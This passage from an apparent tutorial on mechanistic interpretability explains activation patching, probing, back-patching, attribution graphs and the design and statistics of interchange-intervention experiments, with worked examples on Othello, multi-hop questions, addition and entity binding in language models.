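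An untrained copy of the network is a useful comparison. In the original study, a linear probe on the untrained network's first layer still got 73% right, since even random weights preserve some trace of the moves played. A researcher who compared the trained network's probe only with blind guessing would attribute too much of its accuracy to training. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% for their own untrained baseline. Always answering "empty" would score higher, so that baseline is probably too weak.

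Probing alone would not have shown that the network uses the board, so the researchers in both studies altered one square in the network's internal state and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues had already done this successfully with their nonlinear probe, making repeated small adjustments to the state. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues only had to add a vector pointing in the "mine" or "yours" direction. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong moves fell from 2.72 without an edit to 0.12 with the older method and 0.10 with the new one. The new labels therefore made the interventions much simpler, but hardly more effective. Nanda and colleagues had to add the vector in several layers, so an account placing the board in a single layer would have failed.

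Later studies found similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with the new labels reached 90.8% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

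If the network works out the board and then the legal moves, the board should be readable in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues increasingly often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the board. This still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in late positions still changed the moves as intended, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has more than one way to find a legal move, and that a simpler one may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty.

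### Swapping whole states

A sweep of coarse swaps tests directly whether a site affects the answer. The researcher takes two similar inputs and swaps the entire state at one site, then repeats this across all layers and positions. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, notes that researchers also sweep over many pairs of prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, separate two uses of swaps. In exploratory work, researchers usually swap one component at a time to see which ones matter. In confirmatory work, they swap many at once to check that a proposed set of components covers everything the task needs. For exploring, the paper recommends prompts that differ only slightly and a continuous measure. For confirming, it recommends a wide range of prompts, and plain accuracy can be good enough. Confirmatory work in their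 sense doesn't require researchers to set a pass mark beforehand.

The cost is one run per site and pair. With 640 sites and 50 pairs, that makes 32,000 runs. Trying every fourth layer first cuts this to 8,000, and Heimersheim and Nanda likewise advise starting with whole states and moving on to smaller components later. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, from the course described earlier, teaches a faster approximation:

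$$\text{effect of a swap} \approx \text{gradient} \cdot (\text{source state} - \text{base state})$$

The gradient measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in each number of the base state, and one backward pass computes it for all sites. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two states. It can be wrong for large swaps, so the researcher should run the promising swaps in full.

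Some hits in a sweep are guaranteed. If the two inputs differ in one token, swapping that token's state before the first layer is the same as changing the input. Swapping the last token's state after the last layer copies the source's answer. The informative sites lie between these extremes, where information about the difference has moved from its original token but the model hasn't finished computing the answer.

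If swapping the state at a site changes the network's answer, something held there affects the answer, but the swap doesn't identify what it is. Suppose the base is "110 cm or 1.2 m", the source is "130 cm or 1.2 m", and replacing the base's state at the "m" with the source's makes the network choose the left length. The state could hold the left number, the left length, the number difference or the verdict that the left is larger, because all four differ between the two inputs.

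Varying the prompts narrows this down. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is Mary, the second name. If the source has "Mary and John" and then "Mary gave", the answer changes to John, who is still the second name. If the source has "John and Mary" and then "Mary gave", the answer is also John, but he is now the first name. A site that responds only to the second source presumably holds the answer's position rather than its name.

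A site may hold the variable even if a swap there has no effect, because the network may have a second copy elsewhere or a backup component that takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. The result can also depend on the direction of the swap. If the model needs both A and B, copying A alone from a successful run into a failing one repairs nothing, but copying A from the failing run into the successful one breaks it. If either A or B is enough, the first swap repairs the failing run and the second has no effect. Testing both directions takes twice as many runs but catches both cases.

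The choice of measure can also create or hide a hit. A component that adds 2 to a token's score may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy changes only if the contribution changes the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, though they warn that a swap can raise this difference merely by damaging the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that such choices can change the conclusions.

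### When the first step comes too late

Biran and colleagues combined decoding and swaps on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first step gives John Lennon, and the second gives Yoko Ono. If the model takes these steps in order, Lennon should appear at "Imagine", the first token where the model has all the information needed to identify him, and Ono should appear at the last token.

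They wrote 82,020 such questions and tested six models. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question where a model already answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions a model got right with those it got wrong even though it could do both steps separately.

When the model answered correctly, the steps appeared in the expected order. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate name (such as Lennon) first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5. Signs of information moving between the two tokens first appeared around layer 10. But Patchscopes found the intermediate name at the first token on only 46% of these questions, so the averages describe fewer than half of them.

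The wrong answers suggested that the model may complete the first step too late, when the remaining layers lack the knowledge needed for the second. Biran and colleagues tested this by taking the state from a later layer and inserting it at the same token in an earlier layer of a new run. This method, which they call back-patching, gives the model a second pass through some of its layers.

| Model | Intermediate name readable, right answers | Same, wrong answers | Repaired at first-step token | Repaired at last token |
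|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | Layer 8.9 | Layer 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Layer 7.7 | Layer 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Layer 8.9 | Layer 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | Layer 27.1 | Layer 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Layer 5.4 | Layer 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | Layer 5.0 | Layer 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

A question counts as repaired if back-patching works for any pair of layers. A 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs, so some of the high repair rates might be due to luck. A good comparison would be the repair rate for the same number of random changes of similar size. The same generous rule explains why back-patching appears to leave 100% of the right answers intact.

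The layer measurements give only mixed support to the idea that models fail because the first step comes too late. The first step came later in wrong answers than in correct ones in four of the six models, and in one of those the difference was only 0.2 layers. In Pythia 6.9B, which has the highest repair rate in the table, the first step came earlier when the model failed. A second pass may help for reasons unrelated to when the first step finished.

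Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, extended the work to questions with up to four steps. With two steps, they saw the same order. With four steps, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate name at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the other model they tested, the final answer still came after the first intermediate name, at layer 9.5 compared with 5.4.

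An answer can't depend on a step that comes after it, so either the model sometimes recalls a likely answer without taking the steps, which is close to what Liu and colleagues propose, or the decoding is wrong. They acknowledge that Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, but they also found the inversion in Llama with two kinds of filtering. A tool can still miss a name that is already there, so the first layer at which it finds a variable may be later than the layer at which the network computed it.

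### Attribution graphs

Unlike the tools so far, which need a candidate variable or a pair of prompts, an attribution graph yields candidate intermediate steps from a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The graphs are built with a "replacement model", in which 30 million features, many with a recognisable meaning, stand in for the neurons of the MLPs. Each graph shows which features were active on the prompt and how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer. The researchers then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

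For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. Researchers checked the first path by replacing the Texas features in the real model with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Graphs can also point to a site that researchers did not expect. Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the end of that line. Changing these features at the line break altered the last word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

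They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They treat graphs as a source of hypotheses because each one describes the replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results.

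The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which has an important limitation for finding where a variable is held. The replacement model copies the attention patterns of the original run, so the graph shows what moved from one token to another but not why attention moved it. The method also takes a lot of work, because someone first has to train a replacement for the model being studied.

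### A map for 110 cm and 1.2 m

The account that converts both lengths to a common scale and the one that takes the number and unit differences can now go on the same map. The values below are logarithms to base 10, with the metre as the base unit:

| Token | Conversion | Differences | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cm" | The left length (0.04) | The left number (2.04) and its unit (−2), still separate | Yes |
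| "2" | The right number so far | The number difference (1.96) | Yes |
| "m", middle layers | Both lengths (0.04 and 0.08) | Both differences (1.96 and −2) | Yes |
| "m", later layers | The right length is larger | The right length is larger | No |
| "is" | The answer | The answer | No |

Sasaki and colleagues compared the two at the "m". The map shows two further places to look, the "cm" and the "2".

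A coarse sweep can explore both. The base is the original prompt, and the source is the same prompt with 110 changed to 130. Every token after the first number is the same in both prompts, so if a swap at the "2" changes how strongly the network prefers the left length, information about the left number has reached that token and the answer depends on it. The differences account explains why that information would be there, whereas under the conversion account the network needs the left number only to work out the left length at the "cm". Testing four tokens at every fourth layer of a 32-layer model takes 32 swaps per pair instead of 640.

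If the sweep finds nothing at the "2", the differences account may still be right, because the network could subtract the numbers later, at the "m". Under the conversion account, the network could likewise convert the left length only at the "m". "Subtracts at the 2" and "subtracts at the m" are therefore separate accounts that share a program, and the researcher has to write down which one they mean to test. A hit at the "2" would not show which account is right, because the site might hold a plain copy of 110, but it would show where to try a more selective swap.

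The strongest effects in this sweep may well be in the later layers, at the "m" and at the last token. These sites are the least useful for choosing between the two accounts, because the model would hold the same information there under either one.

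## Planning an experiment on which the accounts disagree

A swap can't show which account is right if they all predict the same output, even at the right site, so the inputs need as much planning as the site. In a good pair of base and source inputs, each account predicts a different output, and none of these outputs is the network's normal answer to either input. An account that predicts one of those normal answers can pass merely because the swap did nothing or copied everything from the source.

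Mueller and colleagues write that the source input largely defines the task being tested. Some researchers build part of the rule into their data. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) pairs prompts that use the labels "true" and "false" with prompts that use "cat" and "dog", so the output predicted under the intervention always differs from the output without it.

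### Three orders of addition

Take the network that adds a, b and c, and three rival accounts of what it adds first: a + b, b + c or a + c. The base is (1, 2, 3), and the untouched answer is 6. These are the predictions for four possible sources:

| Source | Site holds a + b | Site holds b + c | Site holds a + c | Source's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| (2, 4, 3) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
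| (2, 1, 5) | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| (2, 4, 7) | 9 | 12 | 11 | 13 |

The source (4, 5, 6) cannot distinguish the three accounts, because they all predict 12. With (2, 4, 3), the accounts make different predictions, but a + b predicts the source's own answer. With (2, 1, 5), a + b predicts 6, which the network would also give if the swap did nothing. Of these four sources, only (2, 4, 7) gives different predictions for the three accounts, none of which matches the source's own answer or the answer the network would give if the swap did nothing.

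The differences between source and base explain the table. Let $d_a$ be the source's a minus the base's a, and likewise for $d_b$ and $d_c$. Swapping a + b changes the answer by $d_a + d_b$, swapping b + c changes it by $d_b + d_c$, and swapping a + c changes it by $d_a + d_c$. The first two changes are equal whenever $d_a = d_c$. For (4, 5, 6) all three differences are 3, so every account predicts an answer 6 higher than the base's. Checking all the conditions shows that a pair is good if the three differences are non-zero and no two have the same absolute value.

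It is easy to accidentally pick a pair of inputs for which two accounts predict the same output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain swaps with the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7). Both a and c are 1 lower in the source than in the base, so the a + b and b + c accounts both predict 20. (The paper gives 19, because it adds 3 and 9 to get 11.) The pair is fine for showing how a swap works, but it couldn't separate these two accounts.

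The differences for (2, 4, 7) are 1, 2 and 4, which have the further advantage that every subset has a different sum. Swapping a site that holds only a gives an output of 7, only b gives 8, and only c gives 10. Each output from 6 to 13 therefore corresponds to one set of numbers that the swap carried over.

However, as with the two words in the entailment task, the researcher cannot tell from any pair of inputs whether the site holds the sum a + b or the two numbers separately. Distinguishing these requires a different swap that tries to replace a alone, which can work if the site holds the numbers separately and should fail if it holds only their sum.

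### How much of the data separates the accounts

A real experiment uses thousands of pairs, and the researcher can check them before running the network. A short script runs every program on every pair and counts the disagreements:

$$\text{separation}(A, B) = \frac{\text{pairs for which } A \text{ and } B \text{ predict different outputs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

It helps to add two dummy accounts to the list, one that always predicts the base's answer and one that always predicts the source's. If a swap moves exactly the variable in account A, scoring the swap against account B gives an IIA of 1 − separation(A, B). The table of separations therefore shows in advance how high a wrong account could score.

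For three-number addition with random pairs, the shares are:

| Condition | Numbers from 1 to 10 | Numbers 1 and 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| a + b and b + c disagree | 93.3% | 62.5% |
| All three accounts disagree | 80.9% | 18.8% |
| They also avoid the base's and source's answers | 45.4% | 0% |

Widening the range of input numbers takes no extra effort and can make an unusable dataset a good one. A wrong account would score only 6.7% with numbers from 1 to 10, but 37.5% with just the numbers 1 and 2. With just 1 and 2, no pair would meet the full rule either, because the differences can't have three different non-zero sizes.

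The researcher can draw only pairs that meet the rule or report the IIA on those pairs separately. Some pairs for which an account predicts no change are still worth keeping, to check whether the swap disturbs the network in other ways. With (2, 1, 5), all three numbers change but a + b stays at 3, so the answer should stay at 6 if the site holds only that sum.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats a general version of the problem in which one seeks the intervention that requires the fewest resources and makes two causal models give different outputs.

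### When there are only two possible answers

The full rule can't hold for a task with only two possible answers, because one of them is always the answer to the base input. A pair can then separate two accounts only if one predicts that the answer will change and the other predicts that it won't. If the network's answer stays the same, either the account that predicted no change is right or the swap had no effect. The researcher therefore needs some pairs where only the first account predicts a change and others where only the second does.

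The conversion and differences accounts of the base input "110 cm or 1.2 m" are an example. The correct answer is the right-hand length, 1.2 m, and the unit difference is −2.

| Source | Source's own answer | After swapping the left length | After swapping the number difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m or 9 m | Right | 5 m against 1.2 m: left | −0.26 − 2 is negative: right |
| 900 mm or 2 m | Right | 0.9 m against 1.2 m: right | 2.65 − 2 is positive: left |

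A change to "left" can't come from either input's finished answer, because both answers are "right". The Alpaca pair from *Interpretability at Scale* works the same way. With enough such pairs, each account implies a different pattern of changes.

### Who loves pie?

The text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" requires a model to remember which person goes with which food. Researchers call this binding. The prevailing view was that language models do it by position: the model works out that "pie" is in the second group and looks up the person in the second group. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this account against two others. Written as programs, they are:

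    Positional
        place   = number of the group that contains the queried word
        answer  = the person or food in group number place

    Lexical
        key     = the queried word
        answer  = the person or food in the group that contains key

    Reflexive
        pointer = a reference to the answer word itself
        answer  = the word that pointer refers to, if it is in the text

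The lexical account, though the most intuitive, doesn't work for every question. In "Tim loves tea", the model reads "Tim" before "tea", so it can't store the link to tea at the token "Tim". This means it can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a token marked "tea". On the reflexive account, the model stores a pointer back to "Tim" at the token "tea". To answer the question, it finds "tea" and follows the pointer to "Tim".

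All three programs answer every normal question correctly. Changing only the question doesn't separate them either. Suppose the base and source contain the same list, but the base asks about Tim and the source about Ann. After the swap, all three accounts predict Ann's food. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore rearranged the people and foods as well:

| Group | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
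| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | Tea | Pie |

They took the state at the last token of the source and put it in the same place in the base. The output now depends on what that state holds:

- If it holds a position, the model looks in group 2, where the source had Ann. The base has Joe there, so the answer is jam.
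- If it holds the word "Ann", the model looks for Ann's group in the base, and the answer is ale.
- If it holds a pointer to "pie", the model finds "pie" in the base and answers pie.
- If the swap has no effect, the answer is still tea.

The pair breaks the rule in one respect, because the reflexive account predicts "pie", which is also the source's own answer. A site that already held the finished answer would therefore give the same result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledged this problem and addressed it in a separate experiment.

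The choice of layer matters for the same reason. In gemma-2-2b-it, the last token held the information needed for retrieval in layers 16 to 18. In later layers it held the retrieved answer, so a swap only copied that answer. For each model, the researchers used the last layer before the answer appeared there.

### Why short lists hid the problem

Much of the earlier evidence for the positional account came from lists of two or three groups. A list of two groups has no middle, so it can't reveal a weakness there. It also allows only two answers. An experiment needs four possible answers, and so at least four groups, to distinguish three accounts from each other and from a swap that had no effect. Two earlier studies with seven groups did find signs of a positional mechanism, but the mechanism predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

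Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups. When the source's question pointed to a group near the beginning or end, the positional account predicted the output almost by itself. For groups in the middle, it was right only about 20% of the time. Many of the remaining answers matched the lexical or reflexive account. Others fitted none of the three exactly but lay close to the position predicted by the positional account, as if the model represented the group's position only approximately, such as somewhere around number 10.

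Most of the tasks have three items per group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", which allows another check. The reflexive account should matter most when the question asks for the first item in a group, because the model reads that item before the others, and the lexical account should matter most when it asks for the last. The results followed this pattern, and both accounts contributed when the question asked for the middle item.

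A list of 20 groups is also a longer text than a list of three, so length alone could have caused the change. To test this, the researchers added filler sentences to the shorter lists until they were as long as the list of 20. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. When the researchers varied that number from three to 20 in two models, the positional account got steadily worse in the middle of the list as the lists grew.

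### Mixing the three accounts

No single account fits these results, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a program that adds up all three. For each group i, it computes a score:

$$Y_i = \underbrace{w_{\text{pos}} \cdot \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2)}_{\text{positional}} + \underbrace{w_{\text{lex}}[i_L] \cdot \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\}}_{\text{lexical}} + \underbrace{w_{\text{ref}}[i_R] \cdot \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}}_{\text{reflexive}}$$

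Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three accounts predict after the swap (2, 1 and 3 in the example above). The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, so it also supports neighbouring groups, and its width σ depends on where $i_P$ is in the list. The other two terms each support a single group.

With 20 groups, the three indices have 20³ = 8,000 combinations. For each combination, the researchers ran 150 swaps and averaged the probabilities that gemma-2-2b-it gave to the 20 possible answers. They fitted the program on 70% of the combinations and divided the rest between validation and testing. The measure is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

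These are the scores on the music task, averaged over questions about the first, middle and last item:

| Program | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| All three accounts, with a bell curve for position | 0.95 |
| All three accounts, with one exact position | 0.85 |
| Bell curve for position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| One exact position only (the prevailing view) | 0.44 |

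The prevailing view scores worse than a uniform guess, partly because of how similarity is measured. Predicting an exact position puts all the probability on one group. If the model gives that group 20%, the similarity is only 0.39, however the model distributes the other 80%. A uniform guess puts some probability on every group, so it always overlaps with the model's distribution more broadly. A proponent of the positional account could reasonably allow some blurring, so 0.76 is a fairer score for it than 0.44. The increase from 0.76 to 0.95 is the evidence for the other two accounts.

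Removing one term at a time shows where each is needed. Without the lexical term, the similarity is 0.94 for questions about the first item and 0.75 for questions about the last. Without the reflexive term, it is 0.69 for the first and 0.92 for the last. This fits the argument from reading order, which the researchers could make without looking at any results.

Each target is an average over 150 swaps, so we can't tell from the score of 0.95 whether the model combines the three signals on every input. The averages would look much the same if the model followed position on some inputs and the queried word on others.

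### A pointer or the finished answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the last token held a pointer to "pie" or the word "pie" itself by changing the source so that its answer didn't appear in the base. In the new source, Ann loves cod, which the base doesn't mention. If the last token's state holds the finished answer, the model should say "cod" after the swap. If it holds a pointer, the pointer has nothing to refer to in the base.

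The model did not output "cod". In a related experiment, when the required word was missing, the model gave a noisy version of the positional answer instead.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the model has the answer but suppresses foods that aren't in the text. The researchers tested this by making the same swap one layer later, where the model had already retrieved the answer. The model then did output "cod", so nothing after that layer suppressed it. The test could still have missed a mechanism that acted only within that one layer.

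Another experiment makes this less likely. With the original pairs, where the source's answer does appear in the base, the researchers blocked the last token from reading the answer word in the list. The model then failed to give the source's answer if the swap came before retrieval, but still gave it if the swap came one layer later. If the state swapped in before retrieval had already held the finished answer, blocking that word shouldn't have mattered.

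(The example in the paper asks about Ann in both the base and the source. The lexical account then predicts "ale", which is the base's own answer. This doesn't affect the choice between a pointer and a finished answer, but that pair couldn't test the lexical account.)

### How far the result carries

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used ten binding tasks to test nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten. They fitted the combined program to those two models on two tasks, and the similarity for each item position was between 0.92 and 0.96.

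The pattern also held when the wording of each group varied. It held at first when filler sentences were added between the groups, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical signal weakened.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) used the same kind of input pair on 22 models and 29 binding tasks to test whether the mix depends on positional encoding, the part of a model's design that supplies information about token order. Thirteen of the models used a standard method called RoPE in every layer, and nine used designs that vary between layers. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in each of the thirteen models and at most 0.53 in each of the nine.

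The gap between the groups is small, but a controlled comparison supports it. In small models trained the same way, limiting positional encoding to layers that see only nearby tokens cut the ratio from 0.30 to 0.14. All nine original models use RoPE, so the finding that language models mostly use position at the ends of a list may apply only to that type of design.

The form of the prompt can matter too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found a similar weakening in the middle when Gemma models tracked objects removed from boxes, but the effect of position on neighbouring boxes mostly disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also reports that models find facts by order of mention, but it describes later facts as crowding together, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the last groups easy to tell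 apart.

### When each account fits only some inputs

The program for binding adds three signals together. Another option is to say that the network works differently on different inputs, and to assign each input to one account. Pîslar and colleagues developed this method using GPT-2-small on two tasks, both small enough to list every input.

In the addition task, the model adds three numbers, a, b and c, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 inputs. After fine-tuning, it made no mistakes. The researchers tested seven accounts of what a layer holds: a, b, c, a + b, b + c, a + c or the total. They searched for each variable across all token positions in a layer.

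Up to layer 4, the researchers could swap each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. Between those layers, the accounts with a + b and with c alone scored higher than the other partial accounts, but neither fitted fully. It makes sense that a + b scored higher than b + c and a + c, since the model reads a and b before c.

The account with the finished total had an IIA of 100% in every layer, including layers where the model hadn't added anything. It always predicts the source's own answer, so its prediction is correct whenever the swap carries over all three numbers. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it leaves out the steps between the input and the answer. They use it for inputs that no other account explains.

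A combined account divides the inputs into cells and gives each cell its own program. In the paper's illustration, the network adds a + b first if a is at most 3, adds b + c first if a is from 4 to 6, and computes the total directly if a is larger. Two numbers then describe how good the combined account is:

- faithfulness, which is the IIA
- strength, which is the share of inputs that do not go to the trivial model

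There is a trade-off between faithfulness and strength. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to a + b gives full strength but may give a low IIA.

To choose the cells, the researchers first swap between every pair of inputs, in both directions, and record how often each account predicts the output. They set a minimum IIA, such as 0.95. For each account, they start with the inputs that work with the most others and keep adding inputs while the average IIA stays above the minimum. They make the largest of these sets a cell for its account, then repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

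In layer 7 of the addition model, combined accounts covered more inputs than single ones when the minimum was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

The other task has 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", in which a "not" can appear before X, before Y and before the bracket. The model again made no mistakes. One solution works out the bracket and then applies the outer "not", while the other first uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside. In layer 10, single accounts covered at most 50% of the inputs with perfect IIA. Some combinations of accounts covered 75%, and one covered 88%.

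### Why a flexible mixture can fit too much

A swap that does nothing could produce most of those percentages, so they are not clear evidence for combined accounts. Suppose that, on one account, the layer holds the value of X after its own "not". This value is True for half of the 64 inputs. When both base and source come from that half, the account predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing always matches the prediction. A single account can therefore cover 50% of the inputs even if the network doesn't hold the variable.

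Now add the account in which the layer holds X itself. Of the 32 inputs that remain, 16 have the same value of X. An ineffective swap passes on all of these too, and the total rises to 75%. These are the most that an ineffective swap could cover, compared with what Pîslar and colleagues report:

| Accounts | Reported coverage at perfect IIA | Possible with an ineffective swap |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 50% or less | 50% |
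| X after its own "not", combined with X | 75% | 75% |
| The "not" before X, combined with X after both "not"s | 88% | 75% |

So only the last row contains evidence that the swaps had an effect, though the swaps in the other rows may have had one too. The figures at the lower threshold, a minimum IIA of 0.8, are no more informative. Every account covered all the inputs at that threshold, but a swap with no effect would already score about 75% for most of these accounts. On random pairs, the account with X after its own "not" and the one with X after both "not"s also agree about 75% of the time, so a network that follows one of them would score nearly as well on the other.

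The addition task is a much better test. The most common sum of two numbers from 1 to 10 is 11, which occurs on 10% of the inputs, so a swap that has no effect could give each account a perfect IIA on at most 10% of the inputs. A researcher can calculate this baseline for any task before running the model.

The method has another loophole, because it scores only swaps between inputs in the same cell. With two cells of equal size, it ignores about half of all pairs of inputs. The more cells a combined account has, the fewer swaps it has to explain.

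Li and colleagues used a DAS-based method to find where Llama-3.1 8B represents the language spoken in a given city. The overall IIA was 14.3%. When they grouped the cities by which swaps worked, one group contained English-speaking cities and another contained Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should not change the model's answer, so these high scores are little evidence of where the model represents the language. Li and colleagues also interpret the scores as a sign that the variable fails whenever the language changes.

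Their results for the binding task are more convincing. They tested only the positional account on lists of ten groups, and just 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The inputs on which the account worked were mostly questions about groups 1, 2, 3 and 10, which matches the weakness in the middle that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. They then selected new inputs with a rule that used only the group's number, and the IIA on those was 90%. The position still varies within this set, so the account has to predict real changes.

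That rule fits on one line, whereas a free division of 1,000 inputs involves 1,000 separate choices. The combined program for binding lies in between. With 20 groups, it has 44 adjustable numbers: one weight for position, 20 each for the lexical and reflexive terms, and three for the width of the bell curve. Because these 44 numbers have to predict thousands of different distributions, the program is much less able to fit noise.

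When a single account fails on some inputs, it is best to look for a short rule that describes where it fails, preferably one with a reason behind it, such as reading order. The test of that rule should include swaps between the cells and separately count the swaps for which the account predicts a change.

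## Fixing the hypothesis before the test

A researcher could keep exploring indefinitely. The clearest sign that it is time to stop is that the surviving accounts make different predictions, which the script that counts disagreements between programs can show before anyone intervenes on the network. The researcher should treat two accounts that agree on every pair as one until someone finds a pair that separates them.

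The list of accounts should also have stopped changing as new error tables come in. If the researcher reads another 200 outputs with a new prompt wording and every wrong answer fits either an account already on the list or no account at all, another table is unlikely to help. If the new wording produces a new kind of mistake, as the random answer labels did for Qwen, it is too early to stop exploring.

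The researcher must also be able to name a result that would reject each account. No failed swap can reject the claim that Qwen holds the left length somewhere, because there is always another site to try. A test could reject a more specific claim, such as that swapping the left length at the last token of the second unit, in layer 20, changes the answer as predicted at least 80% of the time.

### What to write down

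The plan fits on one page. For the two accounts of how Qwen compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variables | Differences account: the number difference. Conversion account: the left length in metres |
| Sites | The last token of the second unit. For each account, the layer where it did best during exploration |
| Input pairs | 1,000 new pairs. On 500 of them only the conversion account predicts a changed answer, and on the other 500 only the differences account does |
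| Score | IIA on each half separately, averaged over three training runs |
| Pass mark | At least 0.80 on both halves. Below 0.60 on either half rejects the account at this site. Anything else is undecided |
| Baselines | A random subspace, the same search in a network with random weights, and a swap that does nothing |
| Held back | Two prompt templates and a list of numbers that nobody has used so far. The test uses only these |

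The two halves need separate scores because a swap that does nothing scores 1 on one half and 0 on the other, which averages to 0.50 and looks like chance. An overall score of 0.75 could likewise come from 1 on one half and 0.50 on the other.

Researchers have no accepted standard for the pass mark. It should be higher than any score a meaningless swap can reach, and no higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. The researcher can run the baselines before setting the mark, since they don't show whether the account is right.

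The plan must also fix how many training runs count and how to combine their scores. DAS starts from a random rotation, so its score varies between runs, and the best of ten runs will be higher than the average.

DAS requires three separate sets of swaps, one to train the rotation, one to choose the site and one for the final test. Researchers often merge the last two, which is a mistake when they have searched many sites.

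### The best of 320 sites

Suppose a model has 32 layers and the prompt has 10 tokens, which gives 320 sites. The researcher tries 100 swaps at each site, half of which should change the answer. Suppose also that no site holds the variable, so that the true accuracy is 0.5 everywhere. The standard deviation of one site's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

A score of 0.65 is three standard deviations above chance. A single site would reach it about once in 570 attempts, but if the 320 sites are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

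$$1 - (1 - 0.00176)^{320} \approx 0.43$$

The best site will typically score about 0.65, and about nine sites will reach 0.60. Those nine would look like a real effect on a coloured map of layers and positions.

A retest of the best site on 1,000 fresh swaps has a standard error of √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.016. If the site's true accuracy is 0.5 and its first score was due to chance, the new score will fall between 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of retests. If its true accuracy is 0.65, that range is 0.62 to 0.68. The sweep and the retest together take 33,000 swaps. Running 1,000 swaps at every site would take 320,000, and the best site could still reach about 0.55 by chance.

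Real sites aren't independent. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers hold similar states. This lowers the best score expected by chance, to about 0.61 if the 320 sites behaved like 40 independent ones. But it also makes lucky sites cluster, so chance can produce a bright patch three layers wide, which is more convincing than a single bright dot.

Using three training runs and four subspace sizes at each site gives the researcher 3,840 scores to choose from, but raises the best score expected by luck only to about 0.68. All of these figures depend on chance being 0.5. If the swaps are unbalanced, the same sweep could produce a much higher score from a swap that does nothing.

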